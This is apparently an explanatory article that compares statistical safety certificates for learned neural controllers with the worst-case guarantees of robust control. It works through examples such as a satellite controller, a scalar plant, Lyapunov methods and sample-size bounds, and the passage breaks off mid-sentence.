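# Statistical safety certificates for learned controllers, compared with the guarantees of robust control

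## Two kinds of safety claim about a controller

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands to it. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a heater. Users want assurance that a controller will keep working when the real system differs from the designer's model, as it always does to some degree. Control engineers have two ways to give that assurance. In robust control, which took shape around 1980, they prove that no system or disturbance within a stated range leads to failure. The statistical alternative is to draw many random cases, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure in the next case. The choice has become more pressing since engineers began to train neural networks as controllers, because a network is easy to simulate a thousand times but much harder to prove things about.

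### The terms, on one satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite that turns using three small reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up, the body turns in the opposite direction. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network entirely in simulation, and the network first turned the satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025.

The satellite is the *plant*, the physical or simulated system under control. The network is a *learned controller*, a rule that maps measurements to actions, with parameters fitted to data or simulations. Once a second, it takes in 39 numbers, including the attitude error, turning rates and wheel speeds, and outputs three wheel torques.

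A plant and a controller that act on each other form a *closed loop*. A controller's error moves the plant and so changes the next measurements, whereas a network that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph arrives next. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) argues that a small error on the training samples is generally not enough to guarantee good closed-loop behaviour, because after an error the loop can reach states that the samples never covered.

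A *run* is one operation of the closed loop from a start to a fixed end time. On InnoCube, a run is one pointing manoeuvre, and the operators eventually limited each experiment to 15 minutes. A *scenario* is one sampled instance of everything uncertain in a run. In the training simulations, it included the satellite's moments of inertia (up to 15% off nominal on each axis), the orbit, a sensor bias that stayed constant through the manoeuvre, and fresh sensor noise at every step. The scenario and the controller together determine the run. *Scenario training* means fitting a controller to a finite sample of N scenarios.

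The *safety property* is a condition that a run either meets or violates. For InnoCube, a natural choice is that the body never turns faster than 20° per second about any axis, since on-board software immediately switches the network off above that rate. The first version of the network to fly was trained without any limit on turning rate, but it still brought all three axes to within 1° of the target 114 seconds after the manoeuvre began. That was a single run in a single scenario, and a safety claim has to cover scenarios that nobody has flown.

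### The two claims

Notation from *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) makes the difference exact. Let θ be the controller's parameters and q a scenario, and let f(θ, q) be a number that is at most zero when the run meets the safety property and positive when the run violates it. For the satellite, f could be the highest turning rate in the run minus 20° per second.

A *worst-case guarantee* names an uncertainty set Q, the plants and disturbances that it covers, and proves:

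> For every q in Q, f(θ, q) ≤ 0.

A *statistical certificate* needs a probability distribution over scenarios instead. The *true risk* R(θ) is the probability that f(θ, q) > 0 for a new scenario q from that distribution. The certificate is then:

> With confidence 1−δ over the dataset of N scenarios, R(θ) ≤ ε.

Calafiore calls a controller of the first kind a robust design and one with R(θ) ≤ ε an "ε-probabilistic robust design" (he writes V for R and β for δ). The use of ε and δ together predates the current interest in neural networks. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, measured the reliability of a randomized method by an accuracy 1−ε and a confidence level 1−δ.

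For InnoCube, a worst-case guarantee might cover every inertia within 15% of nominal and every noise sequence below some stated size. The simulated sensor noise follows a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so someone must choose the noise cut-off that bounds Q. A statistical certificate doesn't need this cut-off. It might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of manoeuvres drawn from the simulator's distribution break the 20° limit.

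Under the certificate, the solution may still break the constraint on part of the uncertainty space, as long as that part has probability at most ε, as *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) explains for convex problems. The certificate does not identify that part, which may contain only odd, harmless cases or the one wind direction that matters.

Some probabilistic claims involve no dataset. Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, works with linear plants and a distance between them called the gap, which lies between 0 and 1. He starts from the known worst-case result that a controller with stability margin b on the nominal plant also stabilises every plant whose gap from the nominal one is less than b. He then lets the plant's parameters follow a normal distribution and shows that the controller stabilises the random plant with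 probability at least 1 − exp(−(b−m)²/(2σ²L²)). Here m is the mean gap, which must be smaller than b, σ is the spread of the parameters, and L limits how fast the gap can change with them. With b = 0.4, m = 0.1 and σL = 0.1, the probability is at least 98.9%. The result has an ε but no δ, because Renganathan assumes the distribution instead of sampling from it. His claim that hard guarantees are impossible when the uncertainty is stochastic is fair for a normal distribution, whose tails reach every parameter value, but too strong in general. A random quantity with a bounded range can also have a worst-case guarantee, and the scalar example below has one for a suitable controller.

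### Why δ is not the probability of an accident

With sampled data there are two layers of chance. The inner layer is the draw of one new scenario, and R is the probability that a fixed controller fails on it. The outer layer is the draw of the dataset, since different scenarios would have given a different bound or a different controller.

A confidence level for the statement "R ≤ ε" is meaningful only if the true risk R or the bound ε depends on the random draw. If both were fixed, the statement would simply be true or false. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), the controller is finished before sampling starts, and ε varies from dataset to dataset. In Calafiore's setting, the user fixes ε beforehand and the N scenarios determine the controller, so the true risk varies.

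Vincent and his co-authors took a fixed controller for a simulated four-legged robot and computed an upper bound on its failure probability from 100 runs, with δ = 0.2. A run counted as a failure if the robot's torso left its normal height range. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with fresh runs to show how often the bound holds. At least 80% of the bounds were valid, consistent with the theorem, but the rest were below the true failure probability. Someone with only one batch of 100 runs could not have known whether their bound was valid.

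δ is the error rate of a procedure. Vincent and colleagues also express it as a false acceptance rate, meaning that a controller whose failure probability exceeds the permitted level passes the test with probability at most δ. The probability that an accepted controller is unsafe is a different quantity, because it also depends on which controllers are submitted. If a team submits only unsafe controllers, every accepted one is unsafe, however small δ is.

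ε bounds the accident rate. If R ≤ 0.3% is true, 10,000 new runs should produce about 30 failures or fewer on average, and the 5% left over from a 95% confidence level does not affect that forecast. If the certificate is false, R is above 0.3%, but large errors are much rarer than small ones. For example, a controller that fails in 1% of scenarios gets through 1,000 independent draws without a failure only about 4 times in 100,000.

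Engineers can also make δ tiny without making the controller any safer. Calafiore reports that values as low as 10⁻¹² are common in scenario design, and speaks of "practical certainty" at that level. A thousand runs without a failure support R ≤ 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only R ≤ 2.7% when δ is 10⁻¹². The second certificate is practically certain to be true, but it still allows about one failure in every 37 runs.

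### One controller, two correct verdicts

Take a plant with a single state x, say the deviation of some quantity from its set point, and one unknown constant Δ:

> x(t+1) = (1.2 + Δ) x(t) + u(t)

Without control and with Δ = 0, the deviation grows by 20% at every step. The controller u(t) = −x(t) gives x(t+1) = (0.2 + Δ) x(t), so after t steps the deviation is (0.2 + Δ)ᵗ times its starting value. The safety property here is that the deviation dies out, which happens exactly when |0.2 + Δ| < 1, or when Δ is between −1.2 and 0.8.

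Suppose the engineer knows that |Δ| ≤ 0.8008. The worst-case test covers the whole interval, and the controller fails it because the multiplier is 1.0008 at Δ = 0.8008. The deviation then grows without limit, though it takes nearly 870 steps to double.

For the statistical test, Δ is uniformly distributed on the same interval. The controller fails for values from 0.8 to 0.8008, a strip of width 0.0008 in an interval of width 1.6016, so the true risk is 0.0008/1.6016, or about 0.05%. The test draws 1,000 independent values of Δ and checks |0.2 + Δ| < 1 for each. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 61%. In that case the certificate is R ≤ 0.3% at 95% confidence, because a controller with a risk above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 checks less than 5% of the time. The certificate is true, since the actual risk of about 0.05% is well below 0.3%.

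The engineer might instead see one failure, which happens with probability 30%. The exact binomial method then gives R ≤ 0.47%, which is also true. But that one failing Δ inside the interval disproves the worst-case claim, which no number of clean draws could have proved. The engineer would need about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the strip at least once. Thin failing regions are also a problem in neural-network training. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that uniform sampling may miss them because they can fill a negligible fraction of the volume, so its method also searches deliberately for the worst points.

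The certificate covers whatever property the engineer checked. Here the engineer tests each Δ with the exact formula. Simulated runs of 500 steps would have been less reliable, because even the worst plant in the set grows by only 49% in that time and could be mistaken for one that settles slowly.

Both verdicts are right, since the set contains plants that this controller fails to stabilise, but they are rare under a uniform draw. A manufacturer who ships thousands of devices, each with its own Δ from that distribution, can expect about one in 2,000 to drift away. A device with Δ = 0.8004 will drift every time, so the figure of 0.3% does not describe its risk. In this case, changing the controller to u = −1.2x fixes the problem with no trade-off. The multiplier is then Δ itself, which never exceeds 0.8008 in size, so the worst-case guarantee holds for the whole set. An engineer who stopped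 at the clean sample would have had no particular reason to look for this change.

At a true risk of 0.05%, the procedure cannot produce a false certificate, because its smallest possible bound is 0.3%. The example so far therefore does not show what δ does. Widening the interval to |Δ| ≤ 0.805 raises the true risk to 0.31%. About 4.5% of all datasets of 1,000 draws will then contain no failure, and each of those will yield the false certificate R ≤ 0.3%. Setting δ = 5% means that this share can be at most 5%. Each false certificate understates the true risk by about 0.01 percentage points.

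### The question between them

Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, derived both kinds of claim about one transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which they trained to imitate optimal controllers for a family of linear plants. Their worst-case theorem covers every starting state in a certain region and limits how far the learned trajectory can stray from the optimal one, provided the network's error stays bounded there. They did not give numerical values for the theorem's constants. For the statistical certificate, they fixed a threshold for excess cost for each of 28 benchmark plants, then simulated 1,000 new runs per plant, varying the physical parameters by up to 10%. Three plants showed no violations, which bounds their probability of a violation at 0.3% with 95% confidence, and no plant's bound exceeded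 3.1%.

A certificate can have a low ε even when the property it certifies is weak. The property in these certificates is near-optimal cost. For the inverted pendulum, the certificate bounds the probability of violation at 1.2%, but its threshold allows a cost of up to about 12 times the optimum.

Control theorists were debating the two approaches before anyone certified a transformer. *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (2008) reports a "common contention" that probabilistic design may be more dangerous than worst-case design, since it accepts that violations can occur. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) argued that probabilistic methods may lead to safer designs. The scalar example cannot settle this, because it takes the interval and the uniform distribution as given. In practice someone must choose both, and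 may choose badly. A worst-case guarantee applies to the real system only if the plant and its disturbances lie inside Q. Vincent and colleagues list two assumptions for a statistical certificate: the simulator reproduces the real uncertainty exactly, and the runs are i.i.d. (independent draws from one fixed distribution). They concede that neither ever holds exactly in practice. It remains an open question whether a statistical certificate can still replace a worst-case guarantee, and how much must be true about the plant, the data and the intended use before it can.

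## What robust control proves, and for which neural controllers

Robust control proves a worst-case guarantee with an inequality that covers the whole uncertainty set but involves only the size of the uncertainty, or only the set's extreme members. Testing the plants one at a time could not establish this guarantee, because the set usually contains infinitely many of them.

### The small-gain theorem

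George Zames proved the small-gain theorem in 1966. To use it, the engineer splits the closed loop into a known part M, which includes the controller, and an uncertain part Δ. Each part's output is the other's input. The *gain* of a part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. If both parts are stable on their own and

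> gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1,

then the closed loop is stable. A disturbance that travels round the loop comes back smaller each time, and the sum of all its echoes is finite.

The scalar plant of the previous section, with the controller u = −x, gives x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + w(t), where w = Δx is the uncertain part. A long constant input of 1 brings x to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and no other input is amplified more, so M has a gain of 1.25. The theorem therefore proves stability for |Δ| < 0.8. On the engineer's interval, |Δ| ≤ 0.8008, the product of the gains is 1.001, so the proof fails, and the loop is in fact unstable at Δ = 0.8008. With u = −1.2x, M has a gain of 1 and the product is 0.8008, so the theorem proves stability on the whole interval.

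The theorem covers unknown constants and also any Δ that changes at every step, depends on the past or is nonlinear, provided its gain stays below the limit. However, it uses only the size of Δ, not its sign. The controller u = −x tolerates any constant down to −1.2, but the theorem covers them only down to −0.8.

For a linear system, the gain is also called the *H∞ norm*. It equals the largest amplification of a sine wave over all frequencies and, with several inputs, over all input directions. The *H₂ norm* instead measures an average, the root-mean-square output when the input is white noise of unit strength. For M above, the H∞ norm is 1.25 and the H₂ norm is 1.02. A weaker controller that left a multiplier of 0.99 would raise them to 100 and 7.1. The loop would then lose stability at Δ = 0.01, a threshold that only the H∞ norm gives directly.

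### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

The difference matters because many optimal controllers minimise an average. The best known is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimises a mean quadratic cost for a linear plant with normally distributed noise. An LQG controller estimates the state from noisy measurements and applies the optimal feedback to that estimate. When the controller can read the exact state, the optimal feedback keeps the loop stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger.

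In 1978, John Doyle showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on state estimates. His counterexample has two states, one input, one measurement, and two tuning constants, one for the state cost and one for the plant noise. If both constants are 60, and the control cost and sensor noise are 1, the closed loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than in the model, or a little over 7% weaker. Larger constants shrink the margin towards zero.

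Doyle's controller is exactly optimal for its model. A network that minimises average cost in a simulator solves the same kind of problem, so a low average cost guarantees nothing about plants that differ slightly from the simulated ones.

### One Lyapunov function for the whole set

Lyapunov's method uses a function V of the state that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every trajectory, the state must approach the target. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero x. For a linear closed loop x(t+1) = Ax(t), V shrinks at least by the factor ρ² at every step if

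> AᵀPA − ρ²P ≼ 0, with ρ < 1.

The inequality AᵀPA − ρ²P ≼ 0 means that the quadratic form xᵀ(AᵀPA − ρ²P)x is never positive. Engineers call it a linear matrix inequality because the unknown P enters it linearly. Finding P is therefore a convex problem that reliable solvers can handle.

A set of plants has *quadratic stability* if a single P satisfies the inequality for every A in the set. When the set consists of all weighted averages of a few corner matrices, checking the corners is enough, because xᵀAᵀPAx is a convex function of A. In the scalar example, P = 1 works because (0.2 + Δ)² < 1 at both ends of the interval.

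A single P also covers parameters that change during a run. V falls at each step whichever plant acts, so the order of the plants doesn't matter. With a separate P for each plant, this argument fails. Take two plants with states (x₁, x₂). The first turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 2x₁). Each plant on its own brings every starting state to zero in two steps. If they alternate, starting with the second, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), and the state keeps quadrupling every two steps, so no common P exists for this pair.

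A statistical test that picks one of the two plants at random and keeps it for the whole run would never detect a failure. If the real plant can change during a run, the test scenarios must include such changes, whereas quadratic stability covers them automatically.

### What the proof costs

The same pair of plants illustrates *conservatism*, the rejection of controllers that would have worked. If the real plant is one of the two and never switches, it is stable even though no common P exists. An engineer who insists on a common P must then choose a more cautious controller or a smaller set of plants.

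Conservatism also arises when a proof ignores the structure of the uncertainty. Suppose that two components have uncertain constant gains δ₁ and δ₂. The known part of the loop multiplies the first component's output by 10 before it reaches the second, and divides the second's output by 10 before it reaches the first. A full trip round the loop multiplies a signal by δ₁δ₂, so the loop is safe while both constants are below 1 in size. The small-gain theorem uses only the largest amplification in the known part, which is 10, so it guarantees safety only while both constants are below 0.1 in size.

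The *structured singular value*, written μ, removes this waste. Its reciprocal 1/μ is the size of the smallest uncertainty with the given structure that makes the loop unstable. In the example, μ is 1, while the plain gain is 10. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard when the uncertain parameters are real numbers, and the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Engineers therefore compute an upper bound on μ by rescaling the signals before they apply the small-gain theorem. Rescaling by ten gives the exact answer in this example, but in general a gap remains between the bound and μ, which adds conservatism. Sampling avoids this difficulty because 1,000 independent runs without a failure support the same risk bound whether the plant has 3 uncertain parameters or 300.

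### Guarantees built into the network

Engineers can carry a worst-case guarantee over to a neural network by restricting what the network may do. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, considered plants of the form

> ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The disturbance w can be anything, even an opponent's choice, as long as it respects the size limit. It can also absorb the difference between a nonlinear plant and its linear approximation.

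Their method starts with ordinary robust control. A matrix inequality yields a linear controller u = Kx and a matrix P such that V falls at a relative rate of at least α under the worst disturbance. Then, at each state, the method works out every action that would achieve the same decrease. When D = 0, these are the actions u with

> 2xᵀPBu ≤ −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖‖Cx‖.

The last term is the most that the disturbance can add to the growth of V. With a = 2BᵀPx and b for the right-hand side, the condition reads aᵀu ≤ b. A final *projection layer* leaves the network's action û unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise moves it to the nearest action that does:

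> u = û − max(0, (aᵀû − b)/(aᵀa)) a.

For the scalar plant ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, P = 1 and α = 1, the condition at x = 1 is u ≤ −2. The layer leaves a network output of −3 unchanged and changes −1.5 to −2. A permitted action always exists because the linear controller's action satisfies the condition. Stability therefore doesn't depend on the network's weights, and it holds during training as well as afterwards.

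Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems. Two were synthetic, with five states and three inputs, and the others were a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor that moves in a plane, and a small electricity grid. The table gives the average quadratic cost over 50 runs, where lower is better, for a robust linear controller, a network with the projection layer, and a network without it. Both networks were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the adversarial runs, each controller faced a disturbance chosen to maximize its own cost.

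| System | Ordinary: linear | Ordinary: projected | Ordinary: unprotected | Adversarial: linear | Adversarial: projected | Adversarial: unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 253 | 33 | 21 | 1009 | 2321 | unstable |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 199 | 80 | 82 | 1900 | 1669 | unstable |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 42.2 | 16.3 | 172.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 64.8 | 26.5 | 137.6 |
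| Microgrid | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 8.91 | unstable |

Under ordinary conditions, the projected network beat the robust linear controller on all five systems, by a factor of nearly eight on the first. Much of the usual performance loss therefore came from the linear controller rather than the stability requirement. Under adversarial conditions, the projected network stayed stable on every system, but its cost was higher than the linear controller's on two of them, and nine times as high on the microgrid. The theorem guarantees that V falls at the rate α but does not bound the cost, which would need a separate bound, possibly a statistical one.

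A network trained against an adversary but without a projection layer became unstable on both synthetic systems, so adversarial training alone did not guarantee stability.

### An acceptance test after training

Engineers can also train a network freely and then test whether the finished controller is provably stable. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, developed such a test for linear plants. They write the controller as

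> η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d,

where y is the measurement, η holds the values of the hidden units and φ is the activation function. Because η appears on both sides, the controller has to solve an equation at every step. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which each layer depends only on earlier ones. In general, the equation has exactly one solution if the matrix of absolute values |W| has its largest eigenvalue below 1.

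The difficulty for a proof is the nonlinear φ. Calafiore and El Ghaoui deal with it as robust control deals with an unknown component, by keeping only a bound on it. The graph of their activation function, a leaky ReLU, lies between the lines of slope 0.5 and slope 1. So for a hidden unit with input z,

> (φ(z) − 0.5z)(z − φ(z)) ≥ 0.

The proof has to cover every curve between the lines with these slopes. Checking only the straight lines in that range would be simpler, and Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this would be enough, but counterexamples later disproved his conjecture.

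The acceptance test looks for a matrix P and non-negative weights Λ such that

> FᵀPF − ρ²XᵀPX + M_Λ ≼ 0.

F maps the state and hidden values to the next state, X picks out the current state, and M_Λ adds up the inequalities for the hidden units, weighted by Λ. The M_Λ term is never negative for values that can occur in the loop, so the rest must be zero or less, and V shrinks by at least the factor ρ² at each step. The test takes the controller's weights as fixed and doesn't depend on how they were obtained, so the guarantee is equally valid for a well-trained network, a badly trained one and one set by hand. A controller that fails the test may still be stable, because the bounds on φ also allow functions that the network doesn't use.

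The paper's fully certified example is small. Its plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the scalar plant of the previous section with Δ = 0, and its controller has two hidden units and hand-set weights. The version of the test that bounds cost gives P = 1.3006, which proves stability and bounds the total discounted cost by 1.3006 times the squared starting value. The exact cost is 1.0744 times the squared starting value, so the bound is 21% too high.

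This proof covers every starting state but only one plant. The controller amounts to u = −1.217x, and simple arithmetic shows that it would also stabilise every plant with |Δ| ≤ 0.8008. The certificate doesn't establish this, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui list margins against disturbances and model error among their open problems. For a second example with two states and a limited actuator, they estimated the cost from 200,000 random starting states, and they present the result as a sampled estimate, not a certificate.

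Actuator limits rule out a proof of global stability for an unstable plant. If x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) and |u| ≤ 1, no controller can stop the growth once |x| exceeds 2. A proof for such a plant must specify a region of starting states and show that the state never leaves it.

### Nonlinear plants and the limits of scale

For nonlinear plants, researchers often train a second network to serve as V. Training enforces the Lyapunov conditions only at sampled states, so a separate program then has to prove them over a whole region. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, did this for plants with bounded disturbances. Their program covers the region with boxes. For each box, it uses the values at the centre and limits on the derivatives to compute a guaranteed bound on the rate of change of V. If the bound proves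 that the Lyapunov condition holds throughout the box, the program moves on. Otherwise it splits the box in two and checks each half.

Their largest system is a robot arm with eight states. Proving that V decreases took about 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 13 seconds for a cart-pole with four states and a network V of the same depth. Such a rise in computing time is hard to avoid with boxes, because halving the width of the boxes in every direction multiplies the number of boxes by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. Sharper bounds save a lot of time, since with the crudest bounds the program had not finished the cart-pole proof after four hours.

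The region that a proof covers can also become very small as the number of state variables grows. On a ring of coupled components, Wei and colleagues proved safety for 87% of the state space with two state variables, 30% with four and 0.85% with eight. Part of this decline is geometric. The largest ball that fits into a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight, and the proved region has to fit inside a box-shaped state space in a similar way. Whatever the cause, more than 99% of the starting states in the eight-variable system have no worst-case guarantee.

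Because the disturbances never stop, these proofs show only that the state enters a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there, not that it reaches the target exactly.

The tools have improved quickly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an established solver. It also reports that the regions it proved were at least five times larger in volume than those from earlier methods. dReal still suffices for small plants. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it to prove the stability of a levitated iron ball, a system with three states. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network architectures that make the Lyapunov function V positive by construction, which shortens the proof.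 It leaves higher dimensions to future work.

Verification also faces a theoretical obstacle. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hyperlyve* that verifying a V built from flat pieces, as ReLU networks produce, is co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes a false V, but no known method can confirm every correct V in polynomial time. Faster programs will make proofs feasible for more networks, but probably not for all of them.

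Unlike stability, safety over a fixed number of steps can be proved without a V. For each step, the program computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach, then checks that this set avoids the unsafe states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran their program on 12 standard tasks from a 2025 verification competition. The required property is false for four of them. The program proved it for six of the other eight, over 20 to 50 steps and with at most six state variables. The proof for an attitude controller with six state variables took 3.5 seconds, but one of the navigation tasks, with only four, took over 14 minutes.

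Neither their program nor any of the five others in the comparison could verify a quadrotor with 12 states or a spacecraft docking task with four. The calculated sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can build up from step to step, so an inconclusive result doesn't mean the loop is unsafe. The docking task shows that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A 12-state aeroplane model took the program only 14.6 seconds, but its property is one of the four false ones, so the result is a set of reachable states, not a proof of safety.

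The eight-state arm is the largest neural closed loop with a proof among these recent examples, though larger ones may exist elsewhere. The satellite network in the previous section takes 39 inputs at each step. Simulating a loop of that size thousands of times is routine, but a proof for it would go well beyond anything in these papers.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the real plant lies in the uncertainty set, which can be true in some states and false in others. Donti and colleagues' bounds for the cart-pole and quadrotor hold only in a box around the balanced position, so they started every run in a smaller box. From there, the decrease in V keeps the state inside the larger box. A strong disturbance that the model doesn't include could still push the state out of the larger box, where the guarantee no longer applies.

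The model's structure must also be right, including the parts that nobody treats as uncertain. The projection layer calculates the permitted actions from the exact state, but a real controller usually has to estimate the state, and Doyle's example shows the danger of that step. The layer also ignores actuator limits, so it may require a force that the motor cannot deliver. How the model represents time matters too. Donti and colleagues prove a decrease in continuous time but simulate in steps of 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous plants with discrete-time approximations and prove safety for those, noting that the closed loop behaves differently in the two settings.

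Finally, the software has to compute what the proof describes. In the quadrotor tests of Donti and colleagues, robust model-predictive control, which also has a theoretical guarantee, became unstable under attack because of numerical errors. Calafiore and El Ghaoui rechecked their matrix inequality after rounding P and Λ to four decimals. Its largest eigenvalue was −0.0000223, which is negative, as the test requires, but a rounding error in the fifth decimal could have changed the result. The device must also run the network that passed the test, with the same weights and nearly the same arithmetic.

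## The 1/√N bound and what it costs

A statistical certificate requires scenarios but no proof about the plant. The number needed depends on how tight the bound must be, how often the controller fails and whether the same scenarios were also used to develop the controller.

### A controller fixed before the test

Suppose the engineer finishes the controller before drawing the N test scenarios. Each scenario yields a 1 if the controller violates the safety property and a 0 otherwise. These N numbers are independent, each has mean R (the true risk), and their average is the empirical risk R̂. The certificate will be false if R̂ falls too far below R, so the engineer needs a bound on the probability that this happens.

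Wassily Hoeffding derived one in 1963. His proof uses the quantity exp(λN(R − R̂)), with λ a positive constant, which becomes huge when R̂ is much too low. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a times its mean with probability at most 1/a. Since the scenarios are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of N equal factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) for any quantity between 0 and 1. Together these steps give

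> Pr(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λNt + Nλ²/8).

The choice λ = 4t makes the right-hand side smallest, at exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With confidence 1−δ,

> R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With N = 10,000 scenarios, lowering δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ only raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Reducing the margin takes many more scenarios. Halving it at the same δ takes four times as many, and a margin of 0.1 points at δ = 10⁻⁶ would take 6.9 million.

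### Why a failure-free test does better

For good controllers, Hoeffding's bound wastes most of the data. A controller with true risk R gets through N scenarios without a failure with probability (1−R)ᴺ, which is below δ whenever R exceeds 1 − δ^(1/N). So after a failure-free test, the engineer can state with confidence 1−δ that

> R ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N), or roughly ln(1/δ)/N.

For the same N and δ as before, this bound is 0.14%, about 19 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin. Doubling the number of scenarios now halves the bound.

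The same reasoning covers tests with failures. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the exact method, known as binomial tail inversion. After k failures, the bound is the ε that solves

> Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The left-hand side is the probability that a controller with true risk ε fails at most k times. The table compares the two bounds for N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

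| Failures | Empirical risk | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.5% | 12.6% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 52.4% | 52.6% |

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses the worst-case variance, which occurs at R = 50%, regardless of the data. The standard deviation of R̂ is √(R(1−R)/N), which for 10,000 scenarios is 0.5 percentage points at R = 50% but only 0.03 percentage points at R = 0.1%.

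The 1/√N rate comes partly from sampling noise, though, and not only from a weakness of the inequality. If the true risk is a fixed positive number, R̂ fluctuates around it by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, so the margin of the exact bound can't shrink any faster. The 1/N rate holds only while the number of failures stays small. The scalar controller with a true risk of 0.05%, for example, has less than a 1% chance of passing 10,000 scenarios without a failure.

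### What training on the same scenarios breaks

Both derivations assume that the scenarios did not influence the choice of θ. Training violates this assumption because it chooses θ to perform well on those scenarios.

Suppose a team has 100,000 candidate controllers, each with a true risk of 1%, which fail independently of one another. A single candidate passes 1,000 scenarios without a failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. On average, about four of the candidates will do so, and the probability of at least one is nearly 99%, so a training procedure that looks for a candidate without failures will almost always find one. If the team then uses the formula for a fixed controller, it will certify R ≤ 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the certificate will be false nearly every time.

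Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues found a gap of this kind in simulation in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024). They trained a neural controller with 864 parameters to steer two robots through a narrow passage, using only 30 sampled starting states. The robots never collided in the training runs but collided in 5.8% of 500 new ones. This difference alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since a controller that collides in 5.8% of runs would complete 30 new runs without a collision about one time in six. The average cost also rose, from 21.79 in training to 23.14 in the new runs.

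### Counting the candidates

One remedy is to ask for a bound that holds for every candidate at once. Hoeffding's inequality with δ/M in place of δ fails for any one candidate with probability at most δ/M. The probability that it fails for at least one of M candidates is at most the sum of these, which is δ. So with confidence 1−δ, every candidate satisfies

> R ≤ R̂ + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2N)).

Statisticians call this step a *union bound*. The bound holds however the team then selects a controller, as long as it listed the M candidates before seeing the data. In the example above, with no observed failures, the bound is about ln(M/δ)/N, or 1.4%, and the certificate is valid again.

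Because the margin depends on the number of candidates M only through ln M, searching a small set adds little to it. With N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a choice among 10,000 candidates raises the margin from 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points. A simple controller with ten parameters of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰ possible settings, and its margin is only 5.9 points. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, so ln M is about 222,000 and the margin is 3.3, or 330 points. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 11 million scenarios.

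The union bound is wasteful because it counts two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight as separate risks, although they fail in practically the same scenarios. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* d counts patterns of failure instead. It is the largest number of scenarios for which some controller in the class produces every possible pattern of failures and successes. For N larger than d, the class can produce at most (eN/d)ᵈ patterns on N scenarios, so a term of order d ln(N/d) replaces ln M. A standard version of the bound has the margin

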